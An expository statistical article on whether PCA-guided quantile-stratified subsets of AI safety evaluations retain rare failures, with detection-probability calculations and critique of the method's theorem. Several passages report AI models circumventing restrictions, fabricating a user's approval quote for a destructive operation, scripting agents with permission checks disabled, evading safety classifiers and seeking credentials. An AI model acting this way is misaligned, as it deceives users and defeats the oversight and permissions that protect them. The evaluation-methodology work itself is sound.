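# Whether quantile-stratified subsets of safety evaluations keep rare failures

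## What a subset of a safety evaluation has to preserve

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves in ways that its developer wants to rule out, such as helping with a dangerous request, deceiving a user or working around a restriction. The evaluator draws up an *evaluation set*, which is the full list of test items, then runs the model on every item and grades the results. An *item* may be a single prompt, a longer task, or an episode in which the model acts as an agent and uses software tools over many steps. A *failing item* is one on which the model being tested shows the unwanted behaviour. Whether an item is failing depends on the model as well as the item, so nobody knows for certain which items are failing until the model has run on them.

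Each run costs money because the model has to generate a response, and then a person or a second model has to judge it. Both steps are more expensive for agents. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) notes that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Repeated attempts add to the cost. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an automated attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 attempts for one model in one configuration.

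Evaluators often run only a subset of an evaluation's items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, the standard evaluation sets that developers use to compare models, and sets two conditions for their common aim. The estimate from the subset must be within a tolerated gap, written ε, of the result on the full set, and the subset must cost less to run. The result is usually a score or a ranking of models. A safety evaluator may also want a failure rate or a single example of a dangerous behaviour, and a subset that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

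### Estimating a rate and finding a failure

Suppose an evaluation set has 10,000 prompts, the model fails on 4 of them, and the budget covers 500 runs. At a rate of 0.04 percent, this is a *rare failure*, meaning one that the model shows on a very small share of items, here usually under one in a thousand. The example assumes for now that the four prompts produce the failure every time they are run, and that the evaluator uses *simple random sampling*, under which every group of 500 prompts is equally likely to become the subset. A subset then contains 0.2 failing prompts on average (4 × 500/10,000), so most subsets contain none.

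Leaving out the four failing prompts barely changes an average score. If a grader marks each response from 0 to 100, those prompts can move the average over the full set by at most 0.04 points.

Subsets preserve the ranking of models much less reliably when all the models are nearly perfect than when they are far apart. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran two small language models on a very large number of variants of one school mathematics problem. They estimated failure rates of 0.0254 and 0.0614 percent, a 2.4-fold difference. But on a random 500 of those variants, an evaluator would expect only 0.13 failures from the better model and 0.31 from the worse, and would usually see two perfect scores.

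The failure rate is even harder to preserve. In the example, the share of failing prompts in a subset of 500 can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 percent, so it can never equal the true rate of 0.04 percent. The standard error, or typical error due to chance, is about 0.09 percentage points, more than twice the true rate. The estimate would be correct on average over many draws, but the evaluator draws only one subset.

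Someone who wants an example of the failure needs at least one of the four prompts in the subset, so that a person can read the response and work out what went wrong. Finding an example is a different goal from estimating the failure rate, and a subset can achieve one without the other. If the subset contains none of the four, the evaluator reports a failure rate of 0 percent when the true rate is 0.04 percent. That meets the standard that Ling and colleagues describe, with ε set at one percentage point or even a tenth of one, but leaves no failure to examine. If an evaluator instead picks 500 suspicious-looking prompts and catches all four, the search succeeds, but the raw failure rate of 0.8 percent is twenty times too high. The evaluator can correct it only by knowing how much more likely the suspicious prompts were to enter the subset than the rest.

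OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) similarly distinguishes stress-testing a model in situations that almost never arise in use from predicting how often a misbehaviour will occur. To predict frequency, OpenAI takes recent de-identified conversations with an older model, removes the older model's response and has the new model write another. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from this method with forecasts from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously made models misbehave. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is about what chance would give. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result fits what one would expect.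 Evaluators collected the challenging prompts because they provoke failures, so the prompts can show that a failure is possible but are poor evidence of how often it happens.

The simulation, by contrast, can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of one million.

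Anthropic's 2026 search for cybersecurity incidents is an example of finding rare failures without estimating their rate. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic eventually scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic needed the transcripts themselves, and a rate of four in 481 million would have been of little use. The flagged group made up about 2 percent of the total and contained all four incidents, whereas a random 2 percent would have contained 0.08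 of them on average.

Developers report serious behaviour at rates well below one in a thousand. When Anthropic monitored internal traffic, it found Claude Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single model outputs). In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. In less than 0.001 percent of completions, the model wrote scripts, which it planned to run, to launch more agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic had earlier reported that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, also in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

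These figures are upper bounds on a share of internal traffic, which for Fable 5.1 included both ordinary use and transcripts of evaluations. An evaluation set built to provoke one kind of failure has a different mix of items, so its failure rate is not directly comparable. But if a failure did occur on 0.01 percent of the items in an evaluation set of 10,000, the set would contain only one failing item, and the running example, which has four, would be an easier case. Anthropic also concedes that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well, which it regards as an inherent limit of behavioural evaluations.

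### The vocabulary of sampling, with eight prompts

An evaluator who wants to do better than a blind draw needs information about the items before the model runs on them. This usually takes the form of a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that describes an item. An *embedding* is a feature vector that a neural network computes from a text, often with hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. Two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose that someone rates eight prompts from 0 to 10 for length and for technical difficulty:

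| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Difficulty | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Quantile bin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The longer prompts are also more difficult, so on a chart the eight points lie close to a rising diagonal. That diagonal is the first *principal component*, the direction along which the prompts vary most. It accounts for about 96 percent of the variation, and a second component, at right angles to it, accounts for the rest. Because the diagonal gives length and difficulty equal weight, a prompt's place along it depends only on the sum of its two numbers.

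*Quantiles* are cut points that divide a ranked list into parts with equal numbers of items. The best-known quantile is the median, which divides the list into two. Three cuts along the first component divide the eight prompts into four *quantile bins* of two prompts each. The bins can differ in width and spacing, and in the table the step from bin 3 to bin 4 is larger than the others. Survey statisticians call any group into which they divide a list before sampling a *stratum*, so quantile bins are one kind of stratum.

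The *retention rate*, written δ, is the share of the evaluation set that the subset is meant to keep. With δ = 0.5, the evaluator draws one prompt at random from each bin. The *inclusion probability* of an item is the chance that it ends up in the subset, which here is one half for every prompt. If the evaluator instead kept both prompts from bin 4, G and H, and one from each of the other bins, the inclusion probability of G and H would rise to 1. To estimate a rate from that subset, the evaluator would count each prompt from bins 1 to 3 twice. In the running example, δ is 0.05, and each of the 10,000 prompts has an inclusion probability of 0.05 under simple random sampling. PCA-QS, the procedure in *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* (2025), applies quantile bins to large data sets and draws a fixed proportion from every group.

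If E is the only failure among the eight prompts, the true failure rate is 12.5 percent, but the four-prompt subset will show either 25 percent or zero. The result depends on a coin toss between E and F, since both lie at the same point on the first component.

### Three things called "the tail"

In statistics, the tail of a distribution is the end where values are extreme and cases are few. People who work on rare failures use "tail" to mean at least three things: unusual inputs, unlikely responses and severe outcomes.

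Unusual inputs are items whose features lie far from those of most other items, such as a prompt in an obscure programming language in a set that is otherwise English conversation. An evaluator can compute how unusual each item is in advance, from the items alone, so bins based on features can be designed to spread a subset across usual and unusual inputs. These bins do not ensure a similar spread across how likely a bad response is or how much harm it would do.

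Unlikely responses arise because a language model normally generates text with some randomness, so the same ordinary prompt can get a good answer 199 times and a bad one once. The chance that one response to a given prompt is a failure is its *per-response failure probability*. The automated attacker in Anthropic's tests, a tool from the outside tester Gray Swan, also made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, against Fable 5.1 and the older model that takes over some of its requests. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, in different scenarios. An evaluator who tried every scenario once would most likely have recorded 14 passes. The attempts may have differed, so some of the variation may have come from the attacker. In the running example, an evaluator who ran a failing prompt once would miss the failure nine times in ten if its per-response failure probability were 0.1, even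 though the prompt was in the subset.

Repeated sampling can separate chance errors from systematic ones. Kim and colleagues collected many responses to each mathematics question and took the majority answer, which removes most isolated slips and leaves the questions that the model tends to get wrong. On one question, about a juggler some of whose golf balls are blue, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures came on versions in which the blue fraction was 2/7. In their printed example, the model calculates two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The wording is ordinary, the model repeats the error across responses, and the error causes no harm. Such failures can therefore be rare across a whole evaluation set without belonging to any of the three tails.

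Severe outcomes are the ones that do the most damage, whatever their frequency. The behaviours that Anthropic saw in less than 0.001 percent of completions included the scripts for launching agents without permission checks and a stray command to delete a standard system file. The company classed the stray command under "somewhat harmless but erratic behaviors", but the scripts could do far more damage. Worrying behaviour can also be common. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password, every production model that it tested tried to get credentials in 100 percent of the runs, so a subset of almost any size would have caught this behaviour.

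## How the subset is drawn from quantile bins

Hui-Mean Foo and Yuan-chin Ivan Chang, statisticians at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, set out the theory of PCA-QS in *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling*. Their *Efficient Data Reduction Via PCA-Guided Quantile Based Sampling* (2026) gives the algorithm step by step and compares it with other ways of shrinking a data set. The eight prompts above needed one component and four bins, but PCA-QS usually combines several components. It uses the components only to sort the items, so the subset contains whole prompts rather than component scores.

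### From a table of features to a list of items

The procedure starts from a table X with one row for each of n items and one column for each of p features. The evaluator first standardises every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the result would depend on the units of measurement. If someone recorded the lengths of the eight prompts in words, from 100 to 900, and left difficulty on its scale from 0 to 10, nearly all the variation in the table would come from length, and the first component would rank the prompts by length.

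The evaluator next computes the principal components, usually through a singular value decomposition, which factors the table X as UDVᵀ. Each column of V holds the weights of one component, and an item's score on that component is the weighted sum of its standardised features. The evaluator keeps the scores on the first k components, with k large enough to account for a chosen share of the variation.

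The items are ranked by their scores on each of these k components, and m − 1 cut points divide each ranking into m quantile bins. With five bins and bell-shaped scores, the cut points lie 0.25 and 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The top bin therefore runs from 0.84 standard deviations above the mean to the highest score. In a set of 10,000 items, the top four would typically lie more than about 3.35 standard deviations above the mean. They would share their bin with 1,996 others, nearly nine in ten of them less than 2 standard deviations above the mean.

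The evaluator then combines the bins into *cells*. An item in the third bin of the first component and the fifth bin of the second belongs to cell (3,5), and with k components there are mᵏ possible cells. From a cell that holds N_g items, the evaluator draws this many at random:

min(⌈δN_g⌉, N_g)

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The minimum caps the draw at the number of items in the cell, which matters only if δ is greater than 1.

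Foo and Chang's example has 10,000 items, two components, five bins per component and a retention rate of δ = 0.05. Each bin holds 2,000 items, and the bins form 25 cells. If cell (3,5) contains 400 items, the evaluator keeps ⌈0.05 × 400⌉ = 20 of them and repeats the draw in the other 24 cells. If every cell held 400 items, the subset would have 500 items.

However, equally filled bins do not guarantee equally filled cells. Principal components are uncorrelated, which rules out only a linear relationship between them. Foo and Chang treat the components as independent, which is correct when the features are jointly normal but not in general. The table shows an invented set of 10,000 items in which high scores on the first component tend to occur with scores at either end of the second.

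| Items in each cell | Second component, bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component, bin 1 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Bin 2 | 200 | 500 | 600 | 500 | 200 |
| Bin 3 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Bin 4 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Bin 5 | 700 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 700 |

Every row and every column adds up to 2,000, yet the cells hold anything from 0 to 1,000 items. At δ = 0.05, the evaluator takes 50 items from the fullest cell, 20 from cell (3,5) and 5 from each cell of 100, for a total of 500. The inclusion probability is 0.05 in every occupied cell, exactly as under simple random sampling. It exceeds 0.05 only where δN_g is not a whole number and rounding up adds an item, which matters most in small cells. (The Python code printed in *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* follows a slightly different rule: it rounds down, but takes at least one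 item from every occupied cell.)

PCA-QS therefore changes which items can appear together but barely changes each item's chance of entering the subset. A simple random subset might contain 12 or 30 items from cell (3,5), whereas a PCA-QS subset always contains 20.

### When the items are prompts

The tests in *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* use simulated data and numerical tables on subjects such as credit-card clients, brain recordings and particle collisions. None of the tests involves a safety evaluation. The dataset closest to text describes 39,644 news articles, but its features are interpretable quantities such as the number of words or images.

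For prompts, the features would normally be the numbers in an embedding, which rarely have an identifiable meaning individually. The choice of embedding determines which prompts lie close together, and so what the leading components measure.

Suppose an evaluation set has 9,000 everyday questions and 1,000 coding tasks, and the embedding gives the coding tasks the 1,000 highest values on the first component. If the evaluator divides the set into ten bins using only that component, the coding tasks fill the top bin, and a subset of 500 always contains exactly 50 of them. With five bins, they fill half of the top bin, and the subset contains 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. Simple random sampling also gives an average of 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. A different embedding might scatter the coding tasks among everyday questions on the same subjects, and the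 bins would then give the evaluator almost no control over how many are drawn.

An embedding may barely reflect some differences that matter for safety. For example, two agent tasks might ask the agent to delete the same folder, but only one includes the user's approval in its instructions. Only the task without approval tests whether the agent waits for permission. An embedding that mainly captures subject matter may give the two tasks almost the same numbers, which would usually put them in the same cell.

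The features must also be available before the model runs. For an agent episode, the evaluator can embed the opening instructions and perhaps a description of the test environment, but not the transcript. Two episodes with nearly identical instructions can differ greatly after a hundred tool calls.

Standardising rescales each embedding coordinate separately, which changes the angles that software often uses to compare embeddings. It also gives a coordinate that barely varies across the evaluation set the same weight as one that varies widely. An evaluator who skips this step keeps more of the embedding's original geometry but departs from the published algorithm.

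Embeddings can also have about as many features as there are items, as in a set of 2,000 prompts with embeddings of 1,500 numbers each. Foo and Chang leave this case to future work because the classical theory of principal components no longer holds there.

### The convergence theorem

*PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* contains a theorem on how closely the sample resembles the distribution behind the data. Its basic assumptions are as follows:

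- The items are independent draws from a single distribution with finite variances.
- No feature is an exact linear combination of the others, and no two components account for equal amounts of variation.
- The scores on the first k components have a bounded joint density, which excludes piles of identical items.

Safety evaluations often violate the independence assumption. For example, the 200 attempts that an automated attacker makes at one scenario in Anthropic's tests are much more alike than 200 unrelated prompts would be.

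Under these assumptions, the sample quantiles approach the true ones:

‖q̂(p) − q(p)‖ = O_p(1/√n)

q(p) stands for the true quantiles of the first k components at level p, and q̂(p) for the quantiles of a sample of n items. The right-hand side means the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so using four times as many items roughly halves it. According to the theorem, this rate holds for all levels between 0 and 1 at once.

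With the further assumption that the scores have bounded fourth moments, which limits how heavy their tails can be, the theorem gives an expected squared distance between the sample's distribution and the true one of order

k^(−2) + m^(−2) + n^(−1).

The three terms are the errors from leaving out components, from coarse bins and from chance. For k = 2, m = 5 and n = 500, they are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.002, each multiplied by an unknown constant. If those constants are similar in size, a larger subset reduces only the smallest of the three errors.

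The last result concerns the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For a density that is smooth and has bounded support, meaning that no score can lie beyond some fixed limit, the theorem states that

D_KL(P_n,k,m ‖ P) = O(n^(−4/(k+4))),

where P_n,k,m is the distribution of the PCA-QS sample and P the true one. Elsewhere the paper gives a faster rate of 1/n, which does not match its own theorem. With two components the theorem's rate is n^(−2/3). With twelve, a number in the authors' recommended range, it is n^(−1/4), and halving the divergence takes 16 times as many items.

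The proof of the quantile result uses all n items in the data set, before the subset is drawn. In effect, it compares the evaluation set with a larger population from which the items supposedly came, but the evaluator wants to know how well the subset matches the evaluation set. A rate of n^(−1/2) also holds for a simple random subset if n is the number of items kept, so the fair value of n in the example is 500, not 10,000.

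### Why a rare region can still vanish

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality turns that rate into a number. For a single component, let F(x) be the share of the population with a score of at most x, and F_n(x) the same share among n independent draws. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that

P(√n · sup |F_n(x) − F(x)| > λ) ≤ 2e^(−2λ²),

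where "sup" stands for the largest gap at any score x, and showed that nobody can improve the constants. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 1.36, and dividing by √500 gives 0.061. With 95 percent confidence, then, the share of items below any given score differs by at most 6.1 percentage points between the 500 draws and the population.

Suppose the four failing prompts in the running example all lie at the far end of one component. They make up 0.04 percent of the set, about 1/150 of the 6.1-point margin, so a subset can omit them and still satisfy the bound. The evaluator would need about 11.5 million draws to reduce the margin to 0.04 percentage points.

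For two components, the margin widens to about 0.10 under a multidimensional bound that *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) takes from Naaman (2021). *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) gives a tighter result near the ends of a distribution. Even so, at the same confidence level, 500 draws may include no items from an end region that holds less than about 0.6 percent of them.

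These bounds assume independent draws, but at the scale of its bins, PCA-QS matches the full set more closely than independent draws would. A subset with exactly 100 items from each fifth of a component matches the full set at every cut point. Within a cell, though, the draw is random. Cell (3,5) holds 4 percent of the set, and a cluster of four items makes up 1 percent of that cell. The subset can include the right share of items from all 25 cells and still miss all four items in the cluster.

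The theorem is also too strong at the extremes. Its proof uses an upper limit on the density to conclude that the quantile error shrinks at the same rate at every level between 0 and 1. The argument needs a lower limit, because where items are sparse, a small error in the share of items becomes a large error in the score. A normal distribution is a counterexample. It meets the assumptions, but its true quantiles go to infinity as the level approaches 1, while the highest quantile of any finite sample is its highest score. The rate does hold at any fixed level, but with a constant that grows towards the ends. For 500 draws from a normal distribution, the typical error is about 0.06 standard deviations at the median and 0.17 at the 99th percentile.

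The Kullback–Leibler result is even less help with rare regions. For densities f_n and f, the divergence is

D_KL(f_n ‖ f) = ∫ f_n log(f_n / f).

The integral weights each region by its share of the sample, so a region missing from the sample adds nothing. If a sample omits a region with 0.04 percent of the items and is otherwise proportional, the divergence is −ln(1 − 0.0004), or about 0.0004. Swapping the two distributions would make the divergence infinite for the same omission.

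The proof of this result contains an error as well. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each item and adds up the bumps, and it starts from a bound on the squared error of that estimate. It then invokes Pinsker's inequality to conclude that the divergence is at most half the squared error. But Pinsker's inequality runs the other way. With natural logarithms, Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, give it as

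½|P − Q|² ≤ D(P ‖ Q),

where |P − Q| is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. A small divergence therefore guarantees that the probabilities are close, but close probabilities do not guarantee a small divergence. Sason and Verdú note that no general reverse inequality exists, since two distributions can be arbitrarily close in this sense and still have an arbitrarily high divergence.

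They do prove an upper bound for the case of finitely many regions:

D(P ‖ Q) ≤ ln(1 + |P − Q|² / (2Q_min)),

where Q_min is the probability of the least likely region. Suppose that P and Q differ by at most 5 percentage points on any event. The upper bound is then about 0.12 if the least likely region holds 4 percent of the probability, and about 2.6 if it holds 0.04 percent. This substitute for the missing step is therefore weakest for exactly the regions that might contain a rare failure.

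The assumption of bounded support rules out long tails. *On Kullback-Leibler Loss and Density Estimation* (Hall, 1987) found that the tails of the density and of the kernel (the shape of the bump) strongly affect how Kullback–Leibler divergence behaves. The kernel in the PCA-QS proof also has bounded support. *On the use of compactly supported density estimates in problems of discrimination* (Hall, 1987) argues that such kernels are unwise under Kullback–Leibler loss because they can make the loss unnecessarily large.

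PCA-QS subsets may still be representative despite these gaps, and in many of the paper's tests they resembled the full data more closely than random subsets did. But even a corrected theorem of this kind would describe only the bulk of the data, and only along the first k components.

### Clusters, heavy tails and other stated limits

Foo and Chang acknowledge that the method relies on linear components, which may work poorly for data that lie along curved surfaces or have strong local structure. They also note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of components, and that many cells can end up sparse or empty.

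They add that strongly skewed components can produce unbalanced groups. Skew alone cannot do this on a single component, because the cut points depend only on the ranking. Groups become unequal when components are related, as in the table above, or when scores are tied, as happens with duplicate prompts.

The most important caveat for safety evaluations comes from *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling*, which warns that PCA-QS assumes the leading components line up with meaningful structure in the data. The components may miss important patterns when the data are heavy-tailed, very noisy or highly multimodal (with several separate clusters). The paper advises users to check first whether the data form roughly one cluster with a clear linear structure. If there are several clusters, it suggests combining PCA-QS with a clustering method.

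Heavy tails are a problem because principal components depend on squared distances. An item 30 standard deviations from the centre contributes as much variation as 900 items at a distance of one, so a few corrupted or extremely long prompts can pull the first component towards themselves. Even then, the bins do little to single out these prompts, because with five bins the end bin holds a fifth of the set. The other items are ranked along a direction that may have little to do with how they differ from one another.

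An evaluation set that pools everyday questions, coding tasks and agent episodes is almost always multimodal, with separate clusters. Large differences between the clusters can dominate the leading components, as in the example with 1,000 coding tasks. Whether a coding task lets the agent delete files may then affect only a later component, which the evaluator has discarded.

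## The chance that a rare failure survives the cut

When PCA-QS uses only one or two components, a set of 10,000 items puts many items in each cell, and the evaluator can calculate the chance that a subset contains a failing item. In the running example, four prompts fail on every run. If the evaluator divides the set along one component into ten bins of 1,000 prompts and uses δ = 0.05, the subset contains 50 prompts from each bin, or 500 in all.

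### The same inclusion probability in every bin

An item's inclusion probability depends only on its own bin. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues) gives it as n_h/N_h, the number of items drawn from bin h divided by the number of items in it. That is 50/1,000, or 0.05, in every bin, including the top one, which is the same as under simple random sampling.

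Taking the same share from every bin is called *proportional allocation*. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, calls the result a self-weighting sample, because its plain average estimates the population average without any correction. This helps an evaluator who wants many different estimates from one subset. But proportional allocation also leaves each prompt's chance of selection at δ, apart from rounding, no matter how many bins there are.

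*PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* describes the aim of the bins as "ensuring that all parts of the distribution are well-represented". The bins represent each part only in proportion to the number of items it holds, so the top tenth of the items supplies a tenth of the subset. The ends would get more than their share if the evaluator instead cut the component into slices of equal width and took the same number of items from each, because the outer slices would hold few items.

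Foo and Chang drew 10 percent samples from simulated data with PCA-QS, with simple random sampling and with leverage score sampling, which is more likely to pick items with extreme feature values. They measured the energy distance between each sample and the full data, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.014 for PCA-QS, 0.033 for simple random sampling and 6.07 for leverage sampling. Foo and Chang attribute the large value to the extreme points that leverage sampling selects. Someone looking for failures among extreme items might want that distortion, and the low score of PCA-QS suggests that it does not produce it.

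### From one item to at least one

Each failing prompt stays out of the subset with probability 1 − δ. If the M failing prompts in a set were drawn independently of one another, all of them would stay out with probability (1 − δ)^M. The *detection probability*, which is the chance that the subset contains at least one failing item, would then be

1 − (1 − δ)^M.

With δ = 0.05 and M = 4, the chance that a subset contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.55 percent, so more than four in five subsets would contain none.

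The draws are not quite independent, because the subset has a fixed size and a prompt that enters it takes up a place. The exact formula for simple random sampling comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For n items drawn from N, it is

1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, the fraction equals

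(9,500/10,000) × (9,499/9,999) × (9,498/9,998) × (9,497/9,997) = 0.8145,

so the detection probability is still 18.55 percent.

With bins, the evaluator calculates the chance of a miss separately in each bin and multiplies the results. If the four failing prompts lie in four different bins, each has a 0.95 probability of being left out, and the detection probability is again 18.55 percent. If all four share the outermost bin, the probability of a miss is (950/1,000) × (949/999) × (948/998) × (947/997), and the detection probability is 18.58 percent. If they share one of 25 cells that hold 400 prompts each, it is 18.61 percent. These figures are the same whether the shared bin or cell lies at the end of a component or in the middle.

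The average number of failing prompts in the subset limits this tiny increase. Whenever every prompt has an inclusion probability of δ, that average is Mδ, here 0.2. Every subset that detects the failure contains at least one failing prompt, so at most 20 percent of subsets can detect it. Detection reaches 20 percent only if the subset can never contain two of the four failing prompts, for instance if all four belong to a bin of 20 from which the evaluator draws one. Proportional allocation with well-filled bins therefore detects the failure about as often as simple random sampling.

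The table gives the detection probability for other numbers of failing items, M. Its last column gives the retention rate needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/M).

| Failing items in the set | δ = 1% | δ = 5% | δ = 10% | δ = 20% | δ needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 95% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 34% | 59% | 53% |
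| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% | 99% | 14% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 3% |

Foo and Chang give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for the retention rate δ. Across that range, the chance of catching at least one of four failing prompts runs from 4 to 34 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the evaluator would have to run about 5,270 of the 10,000 prompts, more than half of the full evaluation. At δ = 0.05, a 95 percent chance requires 59 failing prompts. In a set of 10,000, that is a failure rate of 0.59 percent, which is too high to count as rare.

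The same calculation applies when inspectors check shipments of animals for disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* treats detecting whether a disease is present as a task with its own sample-size formulas, and notes that inspectors can sample either representatively or according to risk. PCA-QS samples representatively in this sense.

Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals*, gives an example with a perfect test and a consignment of 100 animals, 10 of them infected. An inspector would need to test 25 animals to have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the infection. The number of tests needed rises quickly when fewer animals are infected. For a fungus that kills salamanders, European Union rules require inspectors to test every animal in a consignment of up to 62. Brunner assumes that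 3 percent of traded animals carry the fungus and that a swab detects 80 percent of infections. A consignment of 62 would contain about two infected animals, and testing all 62 would produce a positive result about 96 percent of the time, so inspectors could skip almost none of them and still have a 95 percent chance of detection.

A prompt that fails only on some runs is like the imperfect swab. If each failing prompt fails with probability q on each run and the evaluator runs it once, the chance of seeing a failure is about 1 − (1 − δq)^M. With q = 0.1, the 18.55 percent in the running example drops to about 2 percent. Even the full set of 10,000 prompts, run once each, would show a failure only 34 percent of the time. A subset cannot reliably catch failures that the full evaluation would usually miss, though an evaluator could use some of the saved runs to repeat prompts.

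Expressed in terms of δ, the formula can give the impression that large evaluation sets are safer to cut. They are, but only because 5 percent of a larger set is a larger number of runs. The version in *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* uses the number of samples directly:

1 − (1 − d)^n,

where d is the share of animals infected and n the number tested. That survey tested 1,248 stored samples from animals in Thailand. Such a sample would contain at least one positive with a probability of 99.8 percent if 0.5 percent of the animals were infected, and 71 percent if 0.1 percent were. At the failure rate in the running example, 0.04 percent, the figure would be 39 percent.

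For 500 runs at that rate, the formula gives 18.1 percent, slightly below the exact value because it assumes an unlimited supply of items. A 95 percent chance of keeping at least one failure requires about 7,490 runs. A 5 percent subset would be large enough for an evaluator with 150,000 prompts and the same failure rate, since it would contain 7,500 prompts, but not for an evaluator with 10,000 prompts.

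### How wide the outermost bin is

With ten bins, as with five, most items in the top bin of a normally distributed component are only moderately unusual. The bin starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and half of its items lie below 1.64. The top thousandth, or ten items out of 10,000, starts at 3.09. The evaluator draws 50 of the bin's 1,000 items without regard to where they lie within it.

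The draw includes an average of 0.5 items from the top ten. It misses all ten 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for simple random sampling from the whole set.

Narrower bins seem an obvious remedy. *PCA-Guided Quantile Sampling* recommends 20 to 30 bins per component for uses such as anomaly detection, compared with 10 to 15 when speed matters most. The table shows the effect of the number of bins for a single normally distributed component, with 10,000 items and δ = 0.05.

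| Bins | Items in top bin | Start of top bin (standard deviations above the mean) | Items drawn from it | Chance of missing all ten most extreme items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.84 | 100 | 59.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.28 | 50 | 59.7% |
| 25 | 400 | 1.75 | 20 | 59.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.33 | 5 | 58.4% |
| 500 | 20 | 2.88 | 1 | 50.0% |

Going from 5 bins to 100 reduces the chance of a miss by less than two percentage points. With 500 bins, the ten most extreme items make up half of the top bin, so the evaluator's single draw from it has a one-half chance of including one of them. This is the maximum given earlier, because ten items with an inclusion probability of 0.05 each cannot yield a detection probability above one half. Narrow bins spread the sample more evenly along the component, but they do not take a larger share of the sample from its ends.

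Quantile bins therefore sample the tails at the same rate as simple random sampling, since both designs include an extreme item with probability 0.05. That rate is too low for a search for rare failures. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten most extreme items, the evaluator would have to sample them at a rate of about 26 percent, five times the rate PCA-QS uses. For the same chance of including at least one of four failing prompts, the rate would have to be 53 percent, more than ten times that of PCA-QS.

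Four failing prompts at the exact centre of the component would be just as hard to catch as four in the tails. An evaluator can improve the odds within the same budget by sampling more prompts from some bins and fewer from others, but only if the bins sampled more heavily contain the failures.

### What stratification improves

Bins make some estimates more precise because they fix how many items come from each part of the component. If one bin has an unusually high failure rate, fixing the number of items drawn from it removes one source of error from the estimated rate for the whole set.

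Let P be the failure rate of the whole set, P_h the rate in bin h, W_h the share of all items in that bin and f the fraction of the set that the evaluator draws. Under simple random sampling, the variance of the estimated rate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

(1 − f)/n × P(1 − P).

With proportional allocation, it is approximately

(1 − f)/n × Σ W_h P_h(1 − P_h),

a formula that DaCoTA, a European road-safety project, gives in its sampling manual. The two are linked by the identity

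P(1 − P) = Σ W_h P_h(1 − P_h) + Σ W_h(P_h − P)².

The last sum measures how much the failure rate varies between bins, and it is the part of the variance that stratification removes. If every bin has the same failure rate, the sum is zero and stratification does not reduce the variance.

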